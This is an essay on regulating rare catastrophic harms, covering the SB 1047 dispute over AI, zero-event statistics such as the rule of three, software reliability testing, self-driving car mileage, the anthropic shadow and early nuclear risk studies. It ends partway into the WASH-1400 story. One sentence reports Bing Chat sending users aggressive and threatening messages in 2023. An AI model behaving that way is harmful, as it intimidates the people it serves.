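# Rare catastrophic harms and the limits of learning from incidents

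## What is the argument, and whom does it answer?

Much safety regulation grew out of accidents. After a bridge falls or an aircraft crashes, investigators look for the cause, and the authorities write a rule to prevent the same failure. This is ex post regulation, which responds to harm with rules, liability or penalties. Ex ante regulation applies before any harm occurs, as when an agency keeps a new drug off the market until the manufacturer has tested it. Most industries are subject to both.

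People have long worried that the ex post method fails for catastrophic harm, meaning damage so large or irreversible that a society cannot accept it as a way to learn. If the first event of its kind is a catastrophe, a regulator who waits for a record of harm gets the record too late to use it. The worry applies to reactors and pandemics, and since 2024 it has recurred in the dispute over how to regulate artificial intelligence (AI).

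The choice of timing is related to the burden of proof. Under a rule-in standard, someone has to show a danger before the state restricts a technology, while under a rule-out standard, the developer has to show that a danger is absent before going ahead. A legislature can pass ex ante rules under a rule-in standard if it accepts laboratory tests or calculations as showing the danger, so the burden of proof does not determine the timing. Much of the dispute over AI is about whether legislatures should accept such evidence.

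### What learning from incidents requires

An incident is an event outside a test in which a system caused harm or could have done so. Suppose one model of car has twelve brake failures in six million trips, or two per million. The trips are the exposure, which is the amount of operation over which events are counted. Counts of comparable events over a known exposure are called frequency data. Engineers take the failed brakes apart, find a corroded line and replace the part. Over the next six million trips the brakes fail twice, so the engineers have decent grounds for thinking the repair worked.

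That loop depends on conditions so ordinary that people seldom state them. The failures repeated, so engineers could estimate their rate and later see it fall. Society survived the failures, even when drivers died. The cars were similar enough to count together, and engineers could trace the failure to a part. A disaster that happens once provides almost no basis for estimating a rate. When a technology changes between events, the change undermines any comparison between them. This is a problem for AI because developers replace their leading models within months.

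### The demand for observed harm

The dispute over whether to wait for harm before regulating AI peaked in California in 2024, over state senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047). The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to test them for the capability to cause catastrophic harm and take reasonable steps against whatever they found. The duty to test applied before any harm occurred, but Wiener's amendments tied enforcement more closely to actual harm. According to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*, the amended bill let the attorney general sue once harm had occurred or when a threat to public safety was imminent.

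Zoe Lofgren, then the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, objected to the bill in a letter to Wiener of 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She saw "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or weapons from advanced models, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation. She supported rules against "demonstrable" risks and thought the bill addressed hypothetical ones. She also complained that there were no standardized tests yet that a developer could use to confirm that a model might cause such harm. Eight days later, she and seven other California Democrats in Congress urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) then wrote to the speaker of the state assembly that there was no evidentiary basis for such a restrictive law, and that controls on the physical tools for making weapons would do more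 good.

Wiener rejected the claim that the risks his bill addressed were hypothetical. In his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), he pointed out that the developers themselves listed help with biological and other weapons among the dangers of their models. He was blunter about the missing standards, saying that a legislature that waits until they are completely clear will never legislate.

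Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, and both camps have quoted his message. Newsom (2024) wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action". He also wrote that a California law had to rest on "empirical evidence and science", and he faulted the bill for lacking an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. His main complaint was that the bill selected models by size and cost, whatever their use, when smaller specialized models might prove just as dangerous. A trajectory analysis is a study of where capabilities are heading, which can be done before anyone is hurt. So Newsom was not strictly demanding observed harm, although critics of waiting often list him among those who do.

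The purest version of the demand comes from Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, Casado (2024) argued that governments should leave the existing rules for computer systems alone until they understand the marginal risk of AI, meaning the risk it adds to that of older technology. He wrote that discussion of this risk still consisted largely of research questions and hypotheticals. He also cited earlier warnings. Many people had called GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, too dangerous to release, but far stronger models had since been in use for years with little effect on security. Others had warned that faked videos would swing the 2024 US presidential election, and he knew of no meaningful case. These are fair criticisms of the forecasters, but they are weaker evidence about dangers that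 only a more capable model could pose, since no one had run such a model yet.

Academic researchers took a more guarded position. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, asked for a "high evidentiary standard" where lawmakers pursue "highly committal policy", but the seventeen signatories did not ask for proof before every measure. They expected much riskier models in the near future and wanted early warning from laboratory tests as well as reports of harm in use. They also proposed a blueprint that would match policy responses in advance to particular model capabilities or demonstrated harms, so a dangerous capability could trigger a response even if it had harmed no one.

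By 2025 several of the same people had moved further from any demand for observed harm, or at least had spelled out what they meant. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom had commissioned from a group of scholars, counted modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and historical comparison as evidence alongside realized harm. It gave the example of nuclear weapons, whose destructiveness can be predicted reliably without watching one explode. This is a good example of prediction without frequencies, but it fits AI slightly less well. Physicists could calculate a bomb's yield from a well-tested theory, whereas Bommasani and colleagues describe the scientific foundations of modern AI as immature. In July 2025 Rishi Bommasani, the lead author on both occasions, discussed a follow-up article in *Science* in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars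 Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025). He said the article's point was that policy can speed up the production of evidence, so that lawmakers avoid being "paralyzed by the lack of high-quality evidence".

Others have changed their positions less. In the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), Lofgren welcomed the veto and said that any framework for AI risk should rest on empirical data. In the notes to an undated podcast, a16z still argues for "evidence-based, technology-neutral policy" and directs listeners to Casado on marginal risk.

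### The argument in premises

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, collected most of these statements and answered them. They treat the speakers as a loose coalition and warn against judging any of them by a quotation out of context. Their main objection is that the available evidence covers a skewed sample of the risks, so a policy tied to it will systematically neglect some risks.

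Part of the skew comes from companies that disclose little about their failures. In February 2023 Bing Chat, Microsoft's AI search assistant, occasionally sent users aggressive and threatening messages. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so outside researchers could learn little from it. Measurement adds to the skew, because AI's effects on a whole society are much harder to study in a laboratory than a model's score on a test. Harms without precedent are a third source. Casper and colleagues observe that dams, power plants and oil rigs often run well for years before they fail, and that this makes engineers complacent. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, had flown nine times before it broke apart in 1986.

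The reasoning about harms of this last kind goes beyond AI, and one can lay it out in steps:

1. A regulator can learn from observed harm only where harmful events repeat, where society survives them, where they resemble one another, and where someone can find out what caused them.
2. Some technologies may cause harm that is catastrophic the first time it happens.
3. Until that first time the count of such events is zero, and a short record with a count of zero fits a serious risk nearly as well as a negligible one.
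4. The first event would supply information, but at a price that no society would agree to pay for it.
5. A regulator who acts only on observed harm will therefore act too late against harms of this kind, however likely they were.

The lack of observed cases is therefore not a sufficient reason to delay action on such harms, and the decision has to rest on other kinds of evidence. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, made the same point about AI disasters, saying that ideally nobody will ever have evidence of one happening in the real world.

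Few critics who accepted the earlier steps would dispute the final one. Casado and Lofgren would be more likely to ask whether anyone has shown that AI is one of the technologies described in premise 2, a factual question that the premises don't settle. Premise 3 also depends heavily on the word "short", because a clean record over ten million flights is strong evidence of safety, while one over ten flights is very little evidence.

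Casper and colleagues also give a historical reason to distrust calls for more evidence. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s made similar calls, which helped to delay rules for years. Casper and colleagues also note that five of the seventeen signatories of the 2024 academic appeal had industry ties that the article did not list; its publishers later added a general note about unlisted affiliations. Casado openly acknowledges his own interest, and Fortune (2024) reported him saying that a venture capitalist "clearly" has a bias and should be one voice in the debate without driving it. Such interests are a reason to examine the claims more closely, but they do not show that the claims are false.

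Casper and colleagues draw a more modest conclusion than the rhetoric about tobacco might suggest. They separate substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a required nutrition label is process. They concede that thin scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because duties such as registering large models and reporting incidents produce the missing evidence, and waiting to impose them would hold it back.

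They are therefore closer to the 2024 signatories than the two papers' titles suggest, since a reporting duty is hardly "highly committal". They disagree mainly over burdensome restrictions, such as a bar on releasing a model, when the feared harm has never happened.

### Three versions of the argument

People who make this argument often slide between harms of quite different kinds, and its force changes as they do.

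In the mildest version of the argument, the harms are rare but recur, as large reactor accidents and pandemics do. Societies learn from the record of these events, but slowly and with terrible losses, and the few events may differ too much to give a reliable rate. The complaint is then that frequency data are sparse, and a critic can reply that sparse data still count as evidence.

A stronger version of the argument concerns harms that have never happened, so there is no record of the harm itself. Wiener's own examples were a novel pathogen that someone designs with the help of an AI model and a cyberattack that shuts down the electric grid or the banking system. Most of society would probably survive such an event and could write rules afterwards, so the case for acting earlier depends on how much harm the first event would do.

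In the most extreme cases, a catastrophe leaves nobody to learn from it, or leaves survivors who can't repair what they lost. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed dangers that could destroy humanity or permanently cripple its prospects. He argued that trial and error cannot work against them because the error leaves no opportunity to learn. He called instead for foresight and a willingness to accept the burdens of prevention. Premise 4 is close to a logical truth in these cases, but estimates of how likely they are are also at their most speculative.

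Some of the dispute over SB 1047 came from confusing existential risks with lesser catastrophes. Lofgren criticized the bill for its attention to "hypothetical existential risks", the kind Bostrom writes about, and Wiener replied that existential risks were not its focus. An objection to speculation about extinction does not settle whether a state should require tests of whether AI models can help people with pathogens.

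### What an empty record leaves open

The premises don't show that the risk is high, because a harmless technology also has an empty record. Toasters have never caused a catastrophe, and it would be unreasonable to license them on the ground that the first one would come too late to learn from. Anyone who wants to restrict a technology still needs a positive reason to think it dangerous, such as a mechanism, a test result, or a resemblance to something that has already done harm. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and hold that without past data nobody can give a meaningful probability of disaster from human-level AI. If they are right, that weakens the case for confident reassurance as much as the case for confident alarm.

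Examples of disasters that experts foresaw without statistics need careful reading. The Center for AI Policy's *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024) gives two. Geologists expected Mount St. Helens to erupt, though it had been quiet for over a century, and the FBI had intelligence about terrorists training for attacks with aircraft months before 11 September 2001. But the volcano had erupted before, so its eruption is a rare event that recurs. The FBI case is a warning picked out in hindsight, and we would need to count the warnings that came to nothing to know how far to trust the next one.

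Both examples point to the main reply to the argument, which is that disasters seldom happen without precursors. Precursors are events that contain some but not all of the steps of a catastrophe, and they can be common enough to count even where catastrophes are not. By Casper and colleagues' own account of Challenger, the engineers had safety warnings before the last launch and neglected them. If that is the usual pattern, a regulator can learn from incidents, provided someone notices the small ones and interprets them correctly.

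## How much does a record without disasters prove?

A record without disasters rules out high disaster rates, and the longer the record, the lower the rates it rules out. Statisticians can calculate how low, so "short" in premise 3 can have a definite meaning. The calculation treats the record as a series of independent trials, each with the same chance of disaster, such as the flights of one type of aircraft.

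### The rule of three

Let p be the chance of a disaster in one trial. A single trial passes safely with probability 1 − p, so n independent trials all pass safely with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long clean run would take remarkable luck. By convention, statisticians draw the line at luck that would come up one time in twenty, and solve

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

for p. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, and 3/n is the upper 95% confidence bound. Had the true rate been higher than that, a clean record of this length would have come up less than 5% of the time.

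The bound isn't an estimate of the rate, which could be zero. It also doesn't mean the rate has a 95% chance of being below 3/n, because that claim would require a belief about the rate from before the record began, as well as the record itself.

Doctors use the rule for operations that have not yet gone badly wrong. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who read reports of zero complications, and said it was accurate enough for more than 30 patients (*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*). A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can rule out death rates above 3%, but that would do little to reassure a patient having a minor operation.

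For reactors, the natural unit is the reactor-year, one reactor running for one year. Suppose a regulator wants to show from the record alone that the rate of severe accidents is below 1 per 10,000 reactor-years. Setting 3/n equal to 1/10,000 gives n = 30,000 reactor-years. A fleet of 400 reactors would need 75 years without a severe accident to reach that total.

The numbers for AI are much worse. Suppose, purely for illustration, that five leading developers have operated for four years, or 20 developer-years in total, without causing a catastrophe. The approximation gives an upper bound of 15% per developer per year, and the exact equation gives about 14%. If each developer ran a 14% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe among the five would be 53% a year. So the clean record can't rule out that a catastrophe in the coming year is slightly more likely than not, although no one would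 infer such odds from it either.

If the true risk were 1% per developer-year, which most people would consider intolerable for a catastrophe, there would still be an 82% chance of no disaster in those 20 years. If the risk were one in a million, a clean record would be almost certain. The record therefore favours the lower risk over the higher one by only about 1.2 to 1. Challenger's nine safe flights could not exclude a risk of one in four per flight, whereas ten million safe flights would lower the upper bound to three in ten million.

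People also misuse these bounds by adding or comparing them. According to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, combining such bounds compounds their pessimism beyond the intended 5% level, and using them to compare interventions can produce incoherent assessments. For example, each of the five developers has only four clean years, which gives a bound of 53%, and adding the five bounds suggests up to 2.6 catastrophes a year. Pooling their records first gives about 0.7. Comparing bounds makes a technology with 20 clean years look a hundred times as risky as one with 2,000, though neither has ever failed and the only difference is how long each has been observed.

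### What the prior contributes

Bayesian statisticians start with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each possible rate seemed before the record began, then update it using the record. The Beta distribution is a convenient family of priors for yearly chances. Its two parameters, a and b, work roughly like counts of imaginary earlier years with and without a disaster, respectively. The expected chance of a disaster is a/(a + b) for the first year and falls to a/(a + b + n) after n years without one.

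With a Beta(1,1) prior, every annual disaster rate from 0 to 100% starts out equally plausible. After 20 clean years, the chance of a disaster in the next year is 1/22, or 4.5%. Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the formula behind this estimate in the eighteenth century to find the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. With a Beta(0.01,1) prior, the expected chance starts at about 1%, and the same 20 years lower it to 0.01/21.01, or about 0.05%.

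The two answers differ by a factor of about 95, and nearly all of that difference comes from the priors. The clean years widened the relative gap between the two observers, since the first observer's estimate began only about 50 times as high as the second's. The second prior is also more confident than its 1% average suggests. It puts 87% of its weight on rates below one in a million a year, so someone who holds it was already almost sure that the technology was safe.

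Statisticians have several priors for expressing ignorance, and these give different answers. Beta(0.5,0.5), another standard choice, gives 2.4% after the same 20 years, about half the answer from Beta(1,1). *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends against such priors when no events have occurred, partly because they disagree and partly because a deliberately cautious bound can backfire when used in a further prediction or decision. The paper advises that "it is better to be candid than conservative", which means putting all the available information into the prior and reporting the full range of resulting uncertainty.

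Both sides of the AI debate therefore need to defend their priors. Casado argues that new models add little risk beyond that of older technology, which supports a prior near zero. Wiener lists dangers that the developers themselves acknowledge, which supports a higher one. Twenty developer-years without a disaster could not settle their disagreement.

### What a single event adds

Now suppose that one catastrophe has happened. Statisticians usually model counts of rare events with the Poisson distribution, in which the actual count varies by chance around the number expected for the whole record, μ. The 95% interval for μ excludes values that make a count as high or as low as one too unlikely, with a cutoff of 2.5% on each side. The lower limit is 0.025, where the chance of seeing at least one event, 1 − e^(−μ), is 2.5%. The upper limit is 5.6, where the chance of seeing at most one event,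 e^(−μ) × (1 + μ), is 2.5%.

The interval therefore runs from 0.025 to 5.6, a range of more than two hundredfold. Divided by 20 developer-years, that is about 0.13% to 28% a year. A regulator who waited for the first catastrophe to learn how often they happen would still not know whether to expect a single developer to cause one every four years or every eight hundred.

The upper end of the interval hardly moves, since the same two-sided method gives 3.7 for a record with no events. What changes is the lower end, because a rate of practically zero is no longer credible. For a person who was confident of safety, this is a very large change, as the two Bayesian observers show:

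| Prior | Chance per year before the record | After 20 clean years | After 20 years with one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | 50% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Beta(0.01,1) | 1% | 0.05% | 4.8% |

The catastrophe doubles the first observer's estimate compared with a clean record and multiplies the second's by about 100. Their estimates now differ by a factor of two. Premise 4 was therefore correct that the first event would supply information. It would resolve most of the disagreement about whether the danger was real, though it would do little to narrow the range of plausible rates.

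### When the system changes between trials

All of this assumes that the trials are alike. According to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, a page from a statistics textbook, the rule of three requires independent events with two possible outcomes and a constant probability. The events in AI records are probably not independent, and their probability is probably not constant.

The developer-years are not independent if the developers share weaknesses. Companies that train similar models by similar methods may all be safe, or all be unsafe, for the same reason. In the extreme case, where every developer's record for a given year provides the same information, the 20 developer-years provide only as much information as four, and the bound rises from 14% to 53%.

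A clean record puts an upper limit on the average risk over the period it covers, but a regulator wants to know next year's risk, which may be different if the probability is changing. The rule of three allows up to three expected catastrophes over the whole record. If the rate per developer doubles every year as the models become more capable, then splitting those three across five developers and four years means the rate could reach 0.32 per developer in the fourth year and 0.64 in the fifth. If the rate instead halves every year because developers are getting better at safety, the same record allows only 0.02 in the fifth year, and a count of zero fits both cases equally well.

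One could count only the current models. If each has been in use for six months, the five developers have a combined 2.5 developer-years without a disaster, and the upper bound is 70%. This is probably too strict, since a new model usually shares a good deal with its predecessor, but nobody knows how much of the old record should count.

Engineers met the same difficulty in ordinary software. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a paper on computers that control aircraft, trains and reactors, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out that a forecast from similar products can go wrong because the sample is too small or because the new product does not belong with the old ones. To deal with the second possibility, an engineer would need a convincing measure of how similar two programs are, and Littlewood and Strigini found that no such measure existed.

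They also considered the track record of a development method. If all n earlier products built by the method met their safety targets, and we start from ignorance, the expected chance that the next one will meet its target is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule again. After five successes, the expected chance that the next product will miss its target is one in seven. They thought even this was probably optimistic, because the products are seldom as similar as the formula assumes.

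Fixing a fault usually improves a program, but the fix may introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no limit to how much harm a bad fix could do. The only way they could see to become confident in a fix was to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure, so each repair means building up part of the failure-free record again. Learning from failures and making repairs works well for car brakes, because a brake line is one part with a known job. It works less well for complex software, where a change can have effects far from where the engineer made it.

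### Software too reliable to test

Even a program that never changed would be hard to certify for the most dangerous jobs. For civil aircraft, the most often quoted requirement was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini noted that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure, and each aircraft has several critical systems.

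If a tester starts with a prior meant to represent ignorance and then sees a program run for t hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for another t hours before its first failure. For even odds that the program will survive another billion hours, the tester would need to have already watched it run without failure for a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years.

A stronger prior belief that a program is reliable shortens the test needed to accept it, but most of the conclusion is then assumed before the test begins. In one worked example, a program must have an even chance of surviving a million hours, and the test lasts 1,000 hours. To accept the program after that test, an engineer would need to have believed beforehand that it had almost a 50% chance of lasting a million hours.

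Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) by calculating how long testing would take. They took a system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. Its mean time to failure is ten billion hours, so a tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see it fail. Running ten copies at once would cut the wait to 114,000 years, and running 10,000 would cut it to 114 years. A proper test would take longer still, because a single failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate.

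Programs become more reliable as programmers remove bugs, but extrapolating that improvement doesn't avoid the need for impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli extrapolated it using data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after programmers removed the first bug to less than 0.1% after they removed the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after they removed 23 bugs. But the later bugs cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment, the corresponding times ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

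Bugs that cause frequent failures turn up first, and programmers remove them first, so the bugs that remain are those that rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cited data from some large systems in which about a third of the bugs each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of execution. A tester would be unlikely to meet any particular one, but a system with many such bugs, or with many copies in use, could still fail fairly often.

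Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely receive input. If a system receives one input a month and a tester can try each input in a tenth of a second, testing to the same standard takes about 16 days. Flight-control software handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing it at that rate saves no time.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, about twenty years after writing it, and found its basic message still valid. They accepted that faster computers let engineers simulate very long tests easily, but this moved the doubt to whether the simulation and the program that judges its results are completely trustworthy. A million simulated hours are weak evidence of safety if the simulator omits a condition that would cause a failure, or if a failure occurs and nobody recognizes it. AI developers have a similar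 problem, because they can run enormous numbers of tests before a release but cannot be sure that the tests resemble actual use.

Littlewood and Strigini also complained that readers often misquote them as setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, beyond which no one can verify software. What a tester can show depends on the system and the evidence available. A few lines of code in a reactor's shutdown system are far easier to verify than a national air traffic control network. Others had used their argument to defend certifying aircraft software without a reliability figure, reasoning that nobody could prove one anyway. Littlewood and Strigini rejected this too. If the evidence supports only modest confidence, they wanted engineers to say so and let the public decide whether the risk is acceptable.

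### Miles without a death

Self-driving cars raise the same problem on public roads, where the harm is familiar and people have counted it for decades. In the United States in 2013, drivers travelled nearly three trillion miles and 32,719 people died, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety relative to that rate.

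Self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without killing anyone to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. This follows from the rule of three, since 3 divided by the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

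Cars that are only 20% safer than human drivers would be harder to test than perfect cars, though they would still save thousands of lives a year if everyone used them. To have an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement at the usual level of confidence, the fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years. At the assumed death rate, about 99 people would die during the test, and few regulators would approve an experiment expected to involve that many deaths.

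Google's fleet drove only about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode from 2009 to 2015, with 11 crashes and no deaths. By the rule of three, that record could rule out only death rates more than 200 times the human rate. An outside comparison that Kalra and Paddock cite found that Google's cars might have fewer crashes that damage only property, but it could not support a conclusion about injuries or deaths. Even if a fleet drove 100 million miles without a death, the upper bound on its death rate would be three per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate.

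Less serious harms are far easier to measure. Human drivers cause 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. A fleet with a perfect record could show that it matches those rates after 3.9 million miles for injuries and 1.6 million for crashes. A company can therefore measure its cars' rate of ordinary crashes within months, but it can't measure their rate of fatal crashes for years. Whether a low rate of ordinary crashes also implies a low rate of fatal ones depends on whether the two have the same causes.

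Safety is easier to learn from incidents with self-driving cars than with catastrophic risks. A fatal crash kills a few people and the fleet keeps driving, so regulators can eventually calculate a usable death rate. Kalra and Paddock argued that this takes too long to be done before the cars go on sale.

### The record that survivors see

No one could find an event in the historical record that had wiped out all life on Earth, because no one would be alive to look. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that this distorts estimates of the risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, because those estimates are based on observed frequencies, which systematically understate how often events that destroy observers occur. They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the histories that no one could survive to observe.

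In their worked example, each period of history has a 50% chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and humanity survives an eruption only 10% of the time. If 1,000 planets like ours went through one such period, 500 would have no eruption. The other 500 would have one, and people would survive on just 50 of them. Of the 550 planets where people remain, 50 would have an eruption on record, which is one in eleven. The true chance was one in two, so the frequency in the survivors' records is too low by a factor of 5.5.

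The arithmetic is correct, but the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that it doesn't support the conclusion, because it leaves out the evidence that the survivors survived. If eruptions were that common and that deadly, a long history of survival would be extremely unlikely.

One can check this by extending the case to eleven periods. Suppose geologists on a surviving planet find exactly one eruption in that time and want to compare two possible rates, one eruption every two periods on average and one every eleven. Given that the planet survived, the high rate predicts about one eruption in the record, so finding one favours the high rate by about 4 to 1. Considering only this evidence produces the anthropic shadow. But a planet has only about a 1 in 700 chance of surviving eleven periods under the high rate, compared with 39% under the low rate,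 so survival favours the low rate by about 280 to 1. Together, the record and the planet's survival favour the low rate by about 72 to 1, the same ratio the geologists would have got by treating the eruptions as ordinary coin flips.

Thomas calls the mistake a form of base-rate neglect, like judging a medical test without asking how common the disease is. He also imagines a Martian who studies Earth from a planet where life runs no risk of extinction. She would have existed even if an eruption had killed everyone on Earth, so her existence doesn't limit which histories of Earth she could observe, and she can count Earth's long survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. An Earthling who knows the same facts about both planets has the same evidence about eruptions, so Thomas sees no reason for their estimates to differ.

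The usual analogy in favour of the shadow is a fishing net with six-inch holes. Someone who catches only large fish in such a net learns nothing about whether the pond has small ones. Thomas replies that this depends on why the net has those holes. If its maker designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is evidence that there are no small fish. He argues that we can likewise learn from the existence of people late in Earth's history, even though no one could have observed their absence.

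Thomas makes the same objection to an estimate of the natural extinction rate by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall (2019). Humans have existed for about 200,000 years. Taken at face value, that record favours an annual extinction risk of one in 100 million over one of 7 in 100,000 by about a million to one. Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues worried that a species might take a long time to start studying its past, so that any species that did so would find it had a long one. In the extreme case, where humans became able to look back only recently, the 200,000 years would be no evidence about the risk. Thomas answers that this calculation assumes humanity survived to that point, although that survival is most of the evidence. When he includes it, he gets the original estimate.

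His rebuttal depends on a contested view about probability. The dispute concerns a hypothetical person who knows all about the world's possible histories but not which person in it he is. On some views, when he learns his identity, he should shift his belief towards histories with fewer people. Since fatal eruptions reduce the number of people who ever live, this would change his estimate of how often they happen. Thomas thinks that in ordinary situations we should match our beliefs to the known chances, and not let a theory about someone so strangely ignorant overrule them. He expects this point to be controversial. His position seems reasonable for both coins and volcanoes, because the alternative would make the odds of a coin flip depend on how many people might be born as a result.

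The anthropic shadow could affect only our evidence about disasters that leave no observers. An attack on the electric grid or a pandemic from a designed pathogen would almost certainly leave people to record it, so the absence of such events so far is ordinary evidence whether or not the shadow is real. For human extinction caused by a new technology, we can count the years without it as evidence if Thomas's argument is right, but because the technology is new, there have been only a few.

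## What did nuclear power learn from its few large accidents?

The United States began licensing nuclear power plants in the 1950s, before anyone had a record of accidents at such plants. Regulators most feared a core melt. Uranium fuel keeps producing heat after operators stop the chain reaction, because the radioactive fragments in it continue to decay. If the cooling fails, the fuel can melt and release its radioactivity. Three power plants have had large accidents of this kind: Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. Each changed how the industry worked, but American regulators had been writing rules for more than twenty years before the first.

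### Rules without a record

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, based its licensing on imagined accidents. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes the AEC's approach as a combination of "design basis accidents", conservative design and defence in depth. A company had to show that its plant could survive a set of postulated accidents, such as the sudden break of a large cooling pipe, but the approach did not require anyone to know how often pipes broke. Engineers allowed wide margins and put several barriers between the fuel and the public, the last of them a sealed containment building.

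WASH-740, a study Brookhaven National Laboratory prepared for Congress in 1957, estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage if the reactor lost its coolant and both the emergency cooling and the containment failed. The Atomic Energy Commission polled experts, who put the chance at around one in a million per reactor-year, but it conceded that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude" of the probability.

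Congress had asked for the study while it was preparing the Price-Anderson Act, which it passed the same year. Insurers normally set premiums from past claims, but there were none for power reactors. Insurers would cover only $60 million per plant. The act committed the government to pay up to $500 million more and capped total liability at $560 million, about 8% of the property damage in WASH-740's worst case. The industry was able to start without a claims record because Congress made taxpayers and potential victims bear most of the risk that insurers could not price.

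When the AEC updated WASH-740 in the mid-1960s, it tried to replace the experts' guess with a calculation. One contractor used the short operating record and could show only that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 reactor-years, which would allow two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. Another estimate, which combined judgment, failure data and system diagrams, ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 quadrillion. The AEC's staff considered the estimates useless. The estimated worst case had meanwhile risen to perhaps 45,000 deaths because reactors had become larger, and the AEC did not publish the update.

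### Calculating the chance of a core melt

In 1972 the AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to try again. His team produced the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also called WASH-1400, the first full probabilistic risk assessment of a reactor. In such an assessment, analysts calculate the chance of an accident from the chances of the separate failures that would cause it. The team had little choice of method, because American plants of the relevant type had run for only about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown, which by the rule of three excluded only rates above 1 in 67 per reactor-year.

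The team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from a mishap, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts from a system's failure and works back to the parts that could have caused it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years and the core melts if both emergency pumps then fail. If each pump fails one time in 100, independently of the other, both fail one time in 10,000, and this path leads to a melt once in 10 million reactor-years. Adding up the rates for all the paths gives the estimated total rate of core melts.

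The weakest part of this estimate is the assumption that the pumps fail independently. If one pump failure in ten has a cause that disables both pumps, such as a fire or a shared manufacturing defect, then both fail about one time in 1,000 and the path becomes roughly ten times as likely. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and they can disagree enormously about it. In 1969 a consultant to the AEC's safety advisers allowed for common causes and estimated that emergency shutdowns failed about once in 1,000 attempts. General Electric put the odds of an accident in which the shutdown failed at less than one in 400 trillion. A shared defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany.

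Rasmussen's team estimated one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. According to Wellock, everyone, including Rasmussen, had expected about one in a million. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and common-cause failures, rather than the dramatic breaks that the licensing rules concentrated on. This is probably the best nuclear example of learning without an accident, because regulators learned from a calculation that they had been guarding against the wrong things.

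The executive summary was more reassuring. It compared reactors with fires, air crashes and hurricanes, and claimed that non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people. After critics attacked it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over regulation from the AEC, appointed a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis.

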